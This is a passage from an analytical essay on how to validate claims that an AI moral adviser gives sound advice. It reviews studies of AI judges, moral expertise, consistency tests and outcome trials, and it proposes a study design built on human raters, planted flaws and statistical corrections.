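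Some of the original criteria are too narrow. In one dilemma, a person is thinking of refusing medication, and an answer could earn credit by saying that refusing would leave the therapist without a clear way forward. A good answer might not mention the therapist's plans at all. The new version gives credit for describing the practical consequences of refusing, including the effect on future treatment. Readers can assess examples like this themselves, whatever they think of GPT-5.4 as a judge.

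The 18.4 points are harder to interpret. Broader criteria are easier to meet, so scores would have risen even if the original wording had been fine. The tested models score between 94% and 97% on the rewritten criteria alone, a ceiling effect. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scores slightly higher overall than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new rubrics may be fairer, but they are less useful for distinguishing careful answers from ordinary ones.

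The rule also has a drawback unrelated to AI. A standard built from what most good answers include gives no credit for a point that most of them miss, and people often consult an expert for that kind of point. Only one caseworker might ask whether the brother holds power of attorney, and the answer might decide the case.

In this reassessment, AI judges decided which human criteria were too narrow, helped to rewrite them, matched criteria between the rubrics and scored the answers. Zhu and Lazar saw the danger of relying on AI judges and tested part of it by having judges from three model families apply the generality rule to human and AI rubrics for 100 dilemmas.

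| Judge | Human criteria that passed | AI criteria that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | 82.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.1% | 69.2% |

All three judges ranked the human rubrics below those of all 14 AI models, which is good evidence that the result isn't a quirk of GPT-5.4. The scoring judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also showed no sign of favouring its own answers, since it gave them below-average marks both before and after the rewriting.

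The check supports the 44% figure less well. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three judges. Kimi would have failed only about 30% of the human criteria in the sample, and all three judges agreed on failing just 23.8%. GPT-5.4 also failed nearly a third of the AI criteria, so by its standard the models broke the rule fairly often too.

The check also cannot rule out a preference that all three judges share. AI judges may find philosophers' criteria too specific and models' criteria suitably general because the models phrase theirs as the judges would. A few philosophers could settle much of this by judging a sample of criteria without knowing who wrote them.

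Even so, Zhu and Lazar have weakened the case against AI moral reasoning. Nobody had previously scored people's written answers to the same dilemmas, so a model's 70% was never evidence that it did worse than a person. They acknowledge that their findings about AI reasoning itself are more modest. Their results cover only tidy written dilemmas, and this kind of rubric doesn't test whether the final recommendation follows from the considerations.

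### Who is a moral expert?

Suppose a panel of philosophers approved every criterion. Somebody could still ask why their opinion should count for more than anyone else's.

In 1972, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers know how to spot a bad argument, have thought hard about moral concepts, and have time to work through the facts. He thought it would be surprising if none of that helped. Sceptics reply that philosophers have had these advantages for centuries and still disagree about the basics. Professional training doesn't seem to remove ordinary biases either. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read a set of moral dilemmas affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's.

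Expert disagreement caused a practical problem for MedEthEx, an early AI adviser for doctors. A medical ethicist trained it by saying which response was right in a series of cases, such as a patient refusing treatment. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed. Medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole ethical frameworks, so it could at best predict what one of them would say.

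Even if moral experts exist, a non-expert has to find them. Sarah McGrath argues that morality differs here from subjects like the weather. Anyone can check a forecaster by seeing whether it rains, without knowing any meteorology. Moral judgements have no similar check, because the only way to tell whether they were right is to make moral judgements of one's own. If the sister decides that a philosopher is reliable because he agrees with her about other cases, she is assuming that her own judgements about those cases are reliable.

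Michael Cholbi calls a closely related difficulty the credentials problem. People who need an expert's moral advice on a hard case can't tell whether it is correct, because if they could, they wouldn't need the expert. A doctorate doesn't solve this, since the people who award it would also have to show that their own judgement is sound.

The problem may be less severe than it sounds, because many people can follow an argument they couldn't have thought of. A listener may see at once, for example, that the philosopher was right about the blameless band members. Alvin Goldman, writing about experts in general, listed other clues a novice can use: how well each side answers the other, what other experts think, and the experts' formal qualifications, possible gains and track records. McGrath's objection applies to the use of track records in morality. Judging an AI adviser by how well it answers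 the other side is risky, because a language model can produce a good-sounding answer to almost any objection.

Expertise in parts of a moral question is easier to establish. A logician can show that a recommendation doesn't follow from its premises. A caseworker can say what usually happens to a carer after a report of financial abuse, and anyone can check her answer against the records. But that expertise isn't enough for either of them to know how to weigh the mother's savings against her son's companionship. The developer can report what thoughtful people concluded about that and how much they disagreed.

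### How far human agreement goes

Human agreement can support the first three of the four claims, if the right people do the right task. The third claim is that the advice matches considered judgement. To test it, people have to reach their own view of the case before they see the adviser's, so ratings of how useful the advice seems aren't enough.

The fourth claim, that the advice is morally right, also requires that these people are usually right about such cases. Most of us think careful people are, at least about ordinary cruelty and dishonesty. If so, agreement with them is some evidence that the advice is sound, but it gives the advice no more authority than those people already had. Developers train models on human writing and human feedback, so we would expect the models to agree with people whether or not people are right. A model trained only on British newspapers from the 1890s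 would presumably have agreed with most of their readers that sex between men should be a crime, but its agreement would have been no reason to think they were right.

Agreement with people also can't identify an adviser whose moral judgment is better than theirs. The computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff told Scientific American that models already reason about morality much better than the average person. Suppose he is right, and people choose correctly on 80% of a set of two-option dilemmas. An adviser that agrees with them on 80% of the dilemmas could be right every time, if it disagrees only where they are wrong, or 60% of the time, if it disagrees only where they are right. Its agreement score would be the same in both cases, so the developer could tell them apart only by knowing which of the people's answers were wrong.

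## What can be tested when the right moral answer is disputed?

A developer can find faults in an adviser without knowing which of the answers people give are wrong. Thoughtful people disagree about whether the sister should report her brother, but hardly anyone thinks the advice should depend on how she punctuates the question. Researchers have built tests around requirements like this one, which sound advice must meet whichever answer is right.

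### When one option is better for everyone

Suppose the sister discovers that her mother, while still well, signed an agreement to pay the brother's rent in return for his care. A solicitor approved it, there is plenty of money, and everyone involved wants the arrangement to continue. Reporting the brother would make things worse for all of them, and almost any moral theory would say that advising the sister to do so is bad advice. Economists say that one option Pareto-dominates another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

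Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models on a stricter version, in which everybody affected prefers the same option and every relevant authority permits it. The models made decisions themselves instead of giving advice. In one scenario, a model helps new customers of a financial service, with instructions to be helpful but to link to the online privacy policy instead of explaining it. A customer asks about the company's data policies, and the researchers consider both a direct answer and a link defensible. They then add facts that settle it. In some versions, the customer cites a law that authorises a direct answer. In others, the company's internal documents contain errors, so only the link gives correct information.

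If *c* is the share of these settled cases in which a model picks the better option, its score is

*P* = 2*c* − 1

Half the cases favour each option, so a model that does the same thing every time has a *c* of 0.5 and scores zero.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.43 on this scenario, meaning it chose correctly about 72% of the time. It weighted openness so heavily that it chose to give details even after the legal team had reported the errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. GPT-5.4 scored a perfect 1, although its choices were erratic when no detail of the case determined the right choice.

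Deciding that an option is better for everyone can itself require moral judgement. In another scenario, a confused elderly customer has already refused a more expensive smart-home plan because of the cost. To settle the case in favour of the sale, the researchers have the customer's "supervisory contact" request the plan. The request settles the case only if the contact is looking after the customer's interests, and the sister's brother might be their mother's supervisory contact. Libert and colleagues accept that people could dispute their judgements about unanimity and authority. The test also covers few of the questions that people bring to an adviser, since they seldom need advice when everyone wants the same thing.

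### When a profession has a rule

Some professions have fairly settled rules about certain disputed values. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, wrote 107 scenarios using rules about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality from 24 professional codes and similar documents in medicine, law, finance and national security. In one scenario, a patient asks a doctor whether an operation will affect their return to a physically demanding job they love. It probably will, and the rule requires the doctor to answer candidly.

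The scenarios also cover exceptions. A doctor may withhold information if she believes that hearing it would seriously harm this particular patient, but she must consult a colleague and plan to tell the patient later. Some scenarios meet these conditions, and an adviser that has memorised "always be honest" will fail them. An adviser that makes exceptions too readily will fail the others, which only resemble an exception.

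Twelve models answered each scenario ten times, and on average their recommended actions fitted the rules 95.9% of the time. Their reasons varied much more: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cited the right professional framework in 76.9% of its answers, and Gemma 2 27B in only 25.6%. Many of the other answers appealed to a general principle, such as honesty, without connecting it to the profession. Such an answer may be enough for a user who wants to know what to do, but it gives less reason to expect the adviser to recognise the next exception.

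A second experiment found larger faults. The researchers varied how serious the consequences were, but never enough to change the rule. When a doctor had to decide whether to tell a patient something, Llama 3.1 70B followed the rule every time if the stakes were high but only 8.8% of the time if they were low. On medical confidentiality, ten of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high. Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% at low stakes to 30.0% at high stakes. In both cases, models seemed more likely to disclose information when the situation was more serious. An adviser with this tendency might tell the ill woman's colleague to inform their manager simply because her illness is serious.

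Three of the 12 models also served as the judges who scored the answers. Their overall results were similar, but one judge found the right professional framework in 28.9% of answers, while the other two found it in about half. One apparent failure, on protecting secret information when the stakes were low, was 78 percentage points by majority vote but disappeared when GPT-5.6 Luna was the only judge. No doctor, lawyer or other professional had independently checked the scenarios or the summary of the rules.

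Even with perfect scoring, the test would show only that advice follows a profession's rules, which is close to the second of the four claims. Those rules can be wrong. In the mid-twentieth century, for example, most American doctors thought it better not to tell patients they had cancer.

### Whether the adviser finds the facts that matter

Most test cases include judgments that the adviser would otherwise have to make. A case that begins "a man steals from his mother, who has dementia" already singles out the important facts and calls the act stealing. A real user might write three paragraphs about a family Christmas and mention his mother's bank account in passing.

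*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with members of the public on 12 published cases in its first experiment. Both groups listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and identified what further information would help. Another 590 people compared the responses in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four.

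The second experiment used 12 new cases without the morally loaded language and with the relevant facts placed among irrelevant ones. Each system's results gave it a strength β, with the human responses set at zero. The chance that people prefer a model's response to the human one is then

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

These are the resulting chances of identifying the morally relevant features. A dash means the model's responses did not differ significantly from the human responses.

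| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Three models went from doing as well as people or better to doing worse. The shifts are moderate, since even Claude's response would win about two comparisons in five. On the new cases, no model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion, so the models were weaker mainly at noticing and weighting the facts. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than the public.

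The experiments can't show that highlighting caused the difference, because the two sets of cases described different situations and the first set was already published, so the models may have seen it in training. In both experiments, the researchers had picked the best of several human responses to each case, which made the comparison harder for the models. The assessors were members of the public, so their choices may have reflected style, as in the ratings of "The Ethicist". All six models are now old.

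The 2026 study by Kilov and colleagues, described earlier, reached a more optimistic conclusion with newer models. Earlier comparisons with people suggest that models find the right features in clear cases. Kilov and colleagues therefore argue that if a model lists much the same features after irrelevant stories, details or chat histories are added, it has probably found the right ones in the cluttered case too. As a check, they ran a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. In several conditions, its lists changed so much that they were hardly more alike than lists for unrelated cases, so the method can detect a serious failure.

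A small omission could easily have little effect on the score, which averages how similar each feature is to its closest match. Suppose a model lists ten features of the sister's dilemma, but leaves out who would care for the mother when the case includes a distraction. If the other nine match at 0.86 and the missing one's closest match is 0.60, the average falls only to 0.83. That score would still look excellent, even though the omission might make the advice wrong.

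The two studies also made the task hard in different ways. The 2025 study removed morally loaded words, while the 2026 study selected cases with plenty of them and then added clutter. Newer models may well be better at finding what matters, but the later cases still contained many of the cues that the earlier study removed.

### Changing one detail

An adviser can find the right facts and still not base its recommendation on them. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations. It argues that competence matters for predicting a model's future behaviour and for deciding how far the public should trust it. One adviser might tell the sister to talk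 to her brother first because he provides the care, and another because advice columns usually recommend it. Their advice would be the same, but only the first adviser would have a reason to change it if a paid nurse provided the care.

Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. Pairs of cases that differ in one detail can be used in either, because they show whether the recommendation depends on that detail.

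| Change to the sister's dilemma | What the recommendation should do |
|---|---|
| She rewords her question | Stay the same |
| The family has two sisters instead of a brother and a sister | Stay the same |
| The mother agreed to the payments while she was well | Perhaps change |
| The brother takes more and more money | Stay the same or move in one direction |

Libert and colleagues tested the first and last kinds of change in their three scenarios. For the last kind, they divided the net change in a model's choices by the total movement along the way. Suppose an adviser recommends reporting the brother in 10%, 30%, 60%, 40% and 80% of runs as the sum grows. The net change is 70 points and the total movement is 20 + 30 + 20 + 40 = 110 points, so the score is 70/110, or about 0.64. A perfect score is 1. They also corrected for random variation.

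The models did fairly well on this, with only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scoring below 0.9. In the smart-home scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan 96% of the time when the plan added a trivial fee and 2% when it would take half the customer's monthly pension. GPT-5.4 also recommended the plan less often as the price rose, but its recommendation rate went back up at the highest price.

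Rewording the scenarios had a much larger effect on the models' choices. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same facts and figures. For eight of the nine models, how often the model chose a given option differed by more than 50 percentage points between versions of at least one scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, 99 points, which means it nearly always made one choice with one wording and the opposite choice with another.

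Older models responded too little to consequences and too much to wording. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study of 20 models on dilemmas with two defensible options. The models strongly preferred truth to loyalty, for example, and kept such preferences even when the dilemma specified bad consequences. When the wording changed, leading models gave the same answer only 60% to 80% of the time.

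An adviser that switches between two acceptable options when the wording changes may perform well without being competent in Haas and colleagues' sense. Three forced-choice scenarios are too few to rank models generally. Somebody also has to decide beforehand which details should matter, as with edits that test a judge.

### What happens to people who take the advice

A developer could also check what happens to people after they receive the advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute. In a representative UK sample of 2,302 people, most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed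 its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even when the stakes were high, people followed the advice more than 60% of the time.

The advice group felt slightly worse than the control group straight after the conversation, and the groups did not differ by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but people who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved at least as much. Without a control group, a developer might have taken the improvement among people who followed the advice as proof that it worked. People who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better.

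The trial doesn't show that the advice was useless. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial doesn't compare AI advice with a friend's advice or with none. It covered one conversation with one model, and an extra filter removed harmful replies. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice.

Judging moral advice by its outcomes also requires deciding which outcomes count. Luettgau and colleagues measured the well-being of the person who asked. Suppose the sister reports her brother and, six months later, she is sleeping better and her mother's savings are safe, but her brother has left and her mother is lonely in a care home. Whether that is a success or a failure depends on how much each outcome matters. A Kantian might say that she was right to report him even if it went badly. Sound advice can also lead to a bad result that nobody could have foreseen.

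Outcomes can still expose factual mistakes in moral advice. If an adviser often assures people that a carer will stay after a confrontation, but most carers leave, its advice rests on a false premise.

### Influence is not soundness

The fact that people follow advice is evidence that it is sound only if they follow sound advice more often than unsound advice. Experiments give reason to doubt that they reliably do. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it, and that readers' judgements tended to move towards whichever answer they saw. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on the same kind of dilemma influenced people's judgements whether or not it came with an argument, so its influence can't have depended entirely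 on the quality of the argument.

*Corrupted by Algorithms* (2023) found that AI-written advice could make people less honest, even when they were told it came from an algorithm. A developer who judged that advice by how many people followed it would have counted the dishonesty as a success.

However, people don't follow all the advice they get. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people adopted moral advice less often when its justification was bad, so advice that nobody follows may have an obvious defect. But a language model can write a good justification for bad advice, and people's opinion of an adviser can change for reasons unrelated to its judgement. In the paper's own trial, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Repeated use had more effect on how competent, useful and close the AI seemed to them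 than whether it had personal information about them.

### Why failures show more than passes

In Libert and colleagues' data-policy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave a direct answer when the matter was unsettled, while Kimi K2.6 withheld one 85% to 90% of the time. On a combined measure that included consistency and the settled cases, they scored 0.81 and 0.80, the two highest for that scenario. If only one of these approaches is right in the unsettled case, one of the models is usually wrong, and the scores can't show which.

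Every test of the adviser itself in this section has the same problem. A sound adviser should pass, so a clear failure is evidence of a fault. But an adviser can pass and still give bad advice on disputed questions, for example by consistently undervaluing the mother's interests. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that their 2026 method detects failures more reliably than it certifies success.

Testing an adviser on more settled cases gives a better estimate of its error rate on such cases. If it makes no mistakes on 200 chosen at random, the developer can be 95% confident that this rate is below about 1.5%. That should also raise confidence in the adviser somewhat, because one with generally poor judgement would probably have failed some of them. But the result doesn't put a limit on the error rate for cases like the sister's, where the right answer is disputed.

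The developer also needs to check failures, since the case itself may be flawed, as in the smart-home example. But this usually requires reading only one case and one answer. If the adviser recommends reporting the brother when the payments leave everyone better off and the mother freely agreed to them, the developer can reject that advice without first deciding between Kant and utilitarianism.

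## What would a convincing validation study contain?

The invented developer went directly from an average score of 4.70 to the conclusion that the advice is morally sound. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) sets out a way to examine this kind of inference. The developer writes down every step between the score and the conclusion and what each step assumes, then looks for evidence about the assumptions, starting with the weakest. The more ambitious the conclusion, the more evidence it needs.

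Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt this approach to AI benchmarks and sum it up as

*M* ∧ *A* → *I*

A measurement doesn't imply a conclusion without assumptions. The recommended steps are to define the conclusion precisely, list the assumptions, gather evidence for and against them, and then narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. For example, a study might have to conclude that the advice "meets our rubric" instead of that it is "morally sound".

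For moral advice, the argument has four steps.

| Step | What it assumes | The invented developer's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From an answer to its score | The judge followed the rubric | None, because the only criterion is "moral soundness" |
| From these scores to scores in general | Other dilemmas and other judges would give similar results | 200 dilemmas and one judge |
| From the rubric to moral quality | Answers that do well on the rubric are better advice | None |
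| From moral quality to use | The advice is good enough for people to rely on | None |

AI researchers know the second step best. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are enough to justify it: the model hasn't trained on the test cases, the cases are independent random draws from the population of interest, and there are enough of them. Dilemmas from a public forum could easily fail the first two, and adding more dilemmas would help only with the third.

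The third step is the weakest, so the developer should spend most of the budget on it. Running the judge again would cost little, but it wouldn't strengthen that step.

### Redesigning the evaluation

Suppose the developer starts again with 2,100 questions. Somebody outside the company draws them at random from questions that users have agreed to share, all written after the model finished training. Most will be fairly ordinary, so the outsider also collects a set of hard cases, and the developer reports the results for those cases separately.

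Caseworkers, hospital chaplains and ethicists from several traditions write the rubric before they see any of the adviser's answers. Readers should be able to check each criterion, such as whether the answer tells the sister to find out if her mother agreed to the payments. Some criteria should test whether the advice is practical. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared people's and models' ideas for a third way out of a moral dilemma. The models' ideas generally did better on structural and ethical criteria, but good structure traded off against feasibility.

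At least two judges should come from model families unrelated to the adviser's, and each should see the criteria in a shuffled order. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested four small models on 49 annotated cases, using yes/no questions about matters such as data protection. The models agreed with the annotations between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and reordering the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Dussert also proposes sending cases to a person when the judges disagree. That would catch some errors, but judges with correlated errors can agree on a wrong answer, so people should also read a random sample of all the answers.

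Hiding who wrote each answer is necessary but may not achieve much. Choi and colleagues gave 307 dilemmas to people and 15 models. Each dilemma had its two original options and two added ones, which were a compromise and a reframing of the problem. People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

| Who chose | Chose an added option when people wrote it | Chose an added option when GPT-5 wrote it |
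|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Other closed models | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| Open models | 34.5% | 75.1% |

The models chose from lettered options in shuffled order, so they were probably responding to the text itself. Replacing GPT-5 with an unrelated judge would have removed only a small part of the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of options belonged to different dilemmas and the researchers had filtered the ones GPT-5 wrote. But people who saw the same options chose GPT-5's barely more often than the human-written ones.

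People therefore have to rate some of the answers. The developer could pick 100 of the 2,100 questions at random and recruit three raters from each of five moral traditions, for example Catholic, Sunni Muslim, Confucian, Kantian and utilitarian. Each rater would write what the person should do before reading the adviser's answer, then mark the answer as acceptable or not and explain why. At ten minutes per answer, this would take 250 hours. Rating the plain model's answers and some human advisers' answers to the same questions would bring the total to 750 hours.

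The developer should publish each tradition's acceptance rate as well as the overall one. If 12 of the 15 raters accept an answer, the other three might come from different traditions or might be all three of the Muslim raters. Readers would interpret those results very differently, but the overall rate is the same for both.

### Flawed answers planted by people

The developer also needs to know whether the judge can detect bad advice. A caseworker could edit good answers so that each one breaks a confidence. Other people would compare the two versions of each answer, without knowing which one the caseworker had edited, and confirm that the edited one is worse. The judge would then score the flawed answers mixed in with sound ones. People should add the flaws because a model is unlikely to add a flaw that it can't detect.

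If the judge misses a proportion *p* of such flaws, the chance that it catches all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a judge catches all 59 planted flaws, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 5%. If it misses one, the bound rises to about 7.8%. To lower the bound to 1%, the judge would have to catch 299 flaws without a miss.

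The bound applies only to the kinds of flaw that people planted. Catching 59 answers that break a confidence is no evidence that the judge would notice one that neglects the mother, so the study needs 59 planted examples of each kind of flaw. The judge's verdicts on the sound answers matter too, because a judge that condemned every answer would also catch all 59.

Planted flaws are also useful under a rival view of validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that some theorists treat validity as a property of the test itself, which may depend, for instance, on whether the quality being measured causes the scores. Researchers can test this directly by changing only the moral quality of the advice and checking whether the scores change.

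### Correcting AI scores with a human sample

The raters can't read all 2,100 answers, but their verdicts on 100 can correct the judge's scores for the rest. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a version for judges that pass or fail each answer:

corrected share = share that the judge passes − judge's average error on the human-rated answers

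The error is +1 if the judge passes an answer that people reject, −1 if it fails one they accept, and 0 if the judge and people agree. Suppose most raters accept 74 of the 100 answers. The next table shows the correction for two invented judges that also scored the other 2,000 answers.

| | Lenient judge | More accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, of the 2,000 answers without human ratings | 90% | 78% |
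| Wrongly passed, of the 100 with human ratings | 19 | 6 |
| Wrongly failed, of the 100 with human ratings | 2 | 2 |
| Average error | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Corrected share | 73% | 74% |
| 95% confidence interval | 65% to 81% | 68% to 80% |

The correction removes the lenient judge's bias, so both judges lead to nearly the same estimate. But the 100 human ratings alone would have given an interval of 65% to 83%, so the lenient judge's 2,000 scores added almost no precision. The more accurate judge's scores added about as much precision as 120 more human-rated answers would have.

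*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a refinement called PPI++, which adjusts how much the AI scores contribute. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simpler method, in which the developer uses the AI scores to choose which answers people rate, for example by including some at each score level. The developer would add further corrections only if they improved the result enough to justify the extra work.

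The method can work with few labels when a task has correct answers. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used it to rank models when only 5% of the questions were labeled. The rankings correlated with the true ones at 0.77 on GPQA (difficult science questions) and 0.79 on Omni-MATH (mathematics problems).

For moral advice, the method corrects the scores towards the raters' verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are sound. The 73% estimates the share of answers these raters would accept. If they are too generous to warm, fluent advice, the estimate will be too high by the same amount, and another million AI scores wouldn't reveal the error. The sample must also be random. If the developer picks answers that look interesting, the judge's average error on them may not match its error on the rest.

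### When may an AI judge replace a person?

The developer might want to replace some of the raters with the judge next time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a procedure for deciding whether this is justified. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three caseworkers and the judge score the same 100 answers. The developer sets one caseworker aside and compares her scores and the judge's with those of the other two. The judge wins if

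*J* > *H* − ε

by a statistically significant margin. *J* is the share of answers on which the judge is at least as close to the other two caseworkers as she is, and *H* is the share on which she is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both. The allowance ε reflects the higher cost of human work, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers. The developer repeats this for each caseworker, with a correction for making several comparisons, and the judge passes if it wins at least half of them.

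If *J* is 0.78 and *H* is 0.85 for all three caseworkers, the judge passes with the allowance for experts but fails with the one for crowd-workers. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than every person it would replace. That may be acceptable for sorting drafts, but it is a poor basis for certifying that advice is sound. The developer could set ε to zero for certification.

In the researchers' own tests, nine of the ten datasets had at least one model that passed, but the results varied by criterion. One dataset rated AI-written emotional support for queer teenagers on ten qualities. Every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four others, which often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. A judge of moral advice should have to pass on each criterion separately.

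*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that doesn't need the same people to rate every item. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if the data show that disagreement grows by less than a tenth. On Scruples, a collection of moral judgements about real-life anecdotes, agreement among people was 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha. It rose to 0.45 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one person and fell to 0.08 when Llama-3.2-3B did. Across all the datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings with a standard prompt.

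A model can pass the test with a mixed group of raters but fail with some of the smaller groups within it. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only one of the four passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. The invented developer should therefore run the test within each moral tradition, which is why the design has three raters from each.

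Omar and colleagues advise against relying on the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because in their simulations a judge that answered at random could pass once agreement fell below 0.1. Disputed moral questions may well fall in that range. The test also can't detect errors that the judge shares with people.

### What would count as failure

The developer should publish the conditions for failure before anyone scores an answer, since it is easy to explain away a bad result afterwards. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but they might be:

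- The judge misses any of the 59 planted flaws of one kind, or marks down more than 10% of the sound answers.
- The 95% interval for the share of acceptable answers extends below 70%.
- Raters from any one tradition reject more than 40% of the answers.
- Raters don't accept more of the adviser's answers than of the plain model's.

On the invented figures, the adviser fails the second condition with either judge, although its corrected share is above 70%. The developer could rate more answers to narrow the interval, as long as the plan allowed for this in advance. The last condition tests whether the advisory system improves on the plain model. If the adviser fails only this condition, its advice may still be good, but the study has not shown that the extra drafting and criticism help.

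Readers also need to know how the developer made these choices. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, provide 45 reporting questions for anyone who uses an AI judge. They are grouped on five cards, about the context, the criteria, the trial runs, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. Many are routine, such as which model version and prompt the developer used. Others are harder to answer:

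- Should anyone evaluate this concept at all?
- What do the criteria miss, and whose values do they embed?
- What harm could a wrong result cause, and how does this evaluation compare with the alternatives?

The original developer would have to admit that "moral soundness" reflects whatever values the model applied. Chehbouni and colleagues want researchers to validate a judge for each new use, so GPT 5.4's good record on religious conversions would not qualify it to judge moral soundness.

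The cards make weak choices easier to spot, but a developer could answer all 45 questions honestly and still have a score that doesn't measure moral quality. Chehbouni and colleagues designed them around text summarisation, safety training and data labelling, and warn that the cards may not suit every use.

### The minimum evidence for each claim

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The advice meets the rubric | Criteria that a reader can check; people who apply the same rubric to a random sample and reach similar scores; planted violations that the judge catches |
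| 2. The advice is faithful to a named tradition | A rubric based on the tradition's own texts; several of its scholars, independent of the developer, who rate a random sample without knowing who wrote the answers |
| 3. The advice matches people's considered judgement | People who know the facts and reach their own view before reading the advice; results for each group; AI scores corrected with a random human sample |
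| 4. The advice is morally right | The evidence for claim 3, from traditions that disagree with one another; success on settled cases and planted moral flaws; an argument that these people's judgement is reliable on cases of this kind |

The argument in the last row is philosophical as well as statistical. A realist might defend the raters' judgement by pointing to their knowledge and impartiality, while a constructivist might point to the fairness of the process that brought them together. If the raters still disagree after careful thought, the developer should report the disagreement and not claim that the advice is right.

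### Is this stricter than the standard for human advisers?

Requiring an AI adviser to catch 59 planted flaws before it gives advice looks like a double standard, because nobody requires this of a priest or a newspaper columnist, and most people would find it absurd to ask it of a friend. The requirement could also do harm if it kept decent advice from somebody who has nobody else to ask.

Much of this objection disappears once we separate giving advice from advertising its quality. A friend who tells the sister to talk to her brother doesn't also claim that his advice is morally sound and scores 4.7 out of 5. If a priest advertised his advice that way, his parishioners could fairly ask who had done the scoring. The table lists what a developer needs to make each claim, and a developer who can't afford 250 hours of ratings can still offer the adviser and claim less for it.

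There are also reasons to check an AI adviser more carefully. One model may advise very many people, so a fault in its advice could affect thousands of families, while the same fault in a friend's advice would affect one. A friend may also know the brother and will probably hear how things turned out. But many human advisers lack these advantages. A columnist has a large audience, has usually never met the people involved, and may never learn what they did.

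The objection is strongest when a developer claims only that the adviser is as good as the people users would otherwise consult. The redesigned study includes human advisers' answers because that claim should be judged against them, not against perfection. Suppose the raters accept 73% of the adviser's answers and 70% of the human ones. With only 100 questions, that difference is too small to show that the adviser is better, and neither result would meet the 70% condition after allowing for error. It would still be odd to use that result to warn the sister against the AI adviser and send her to the human advisers instead.
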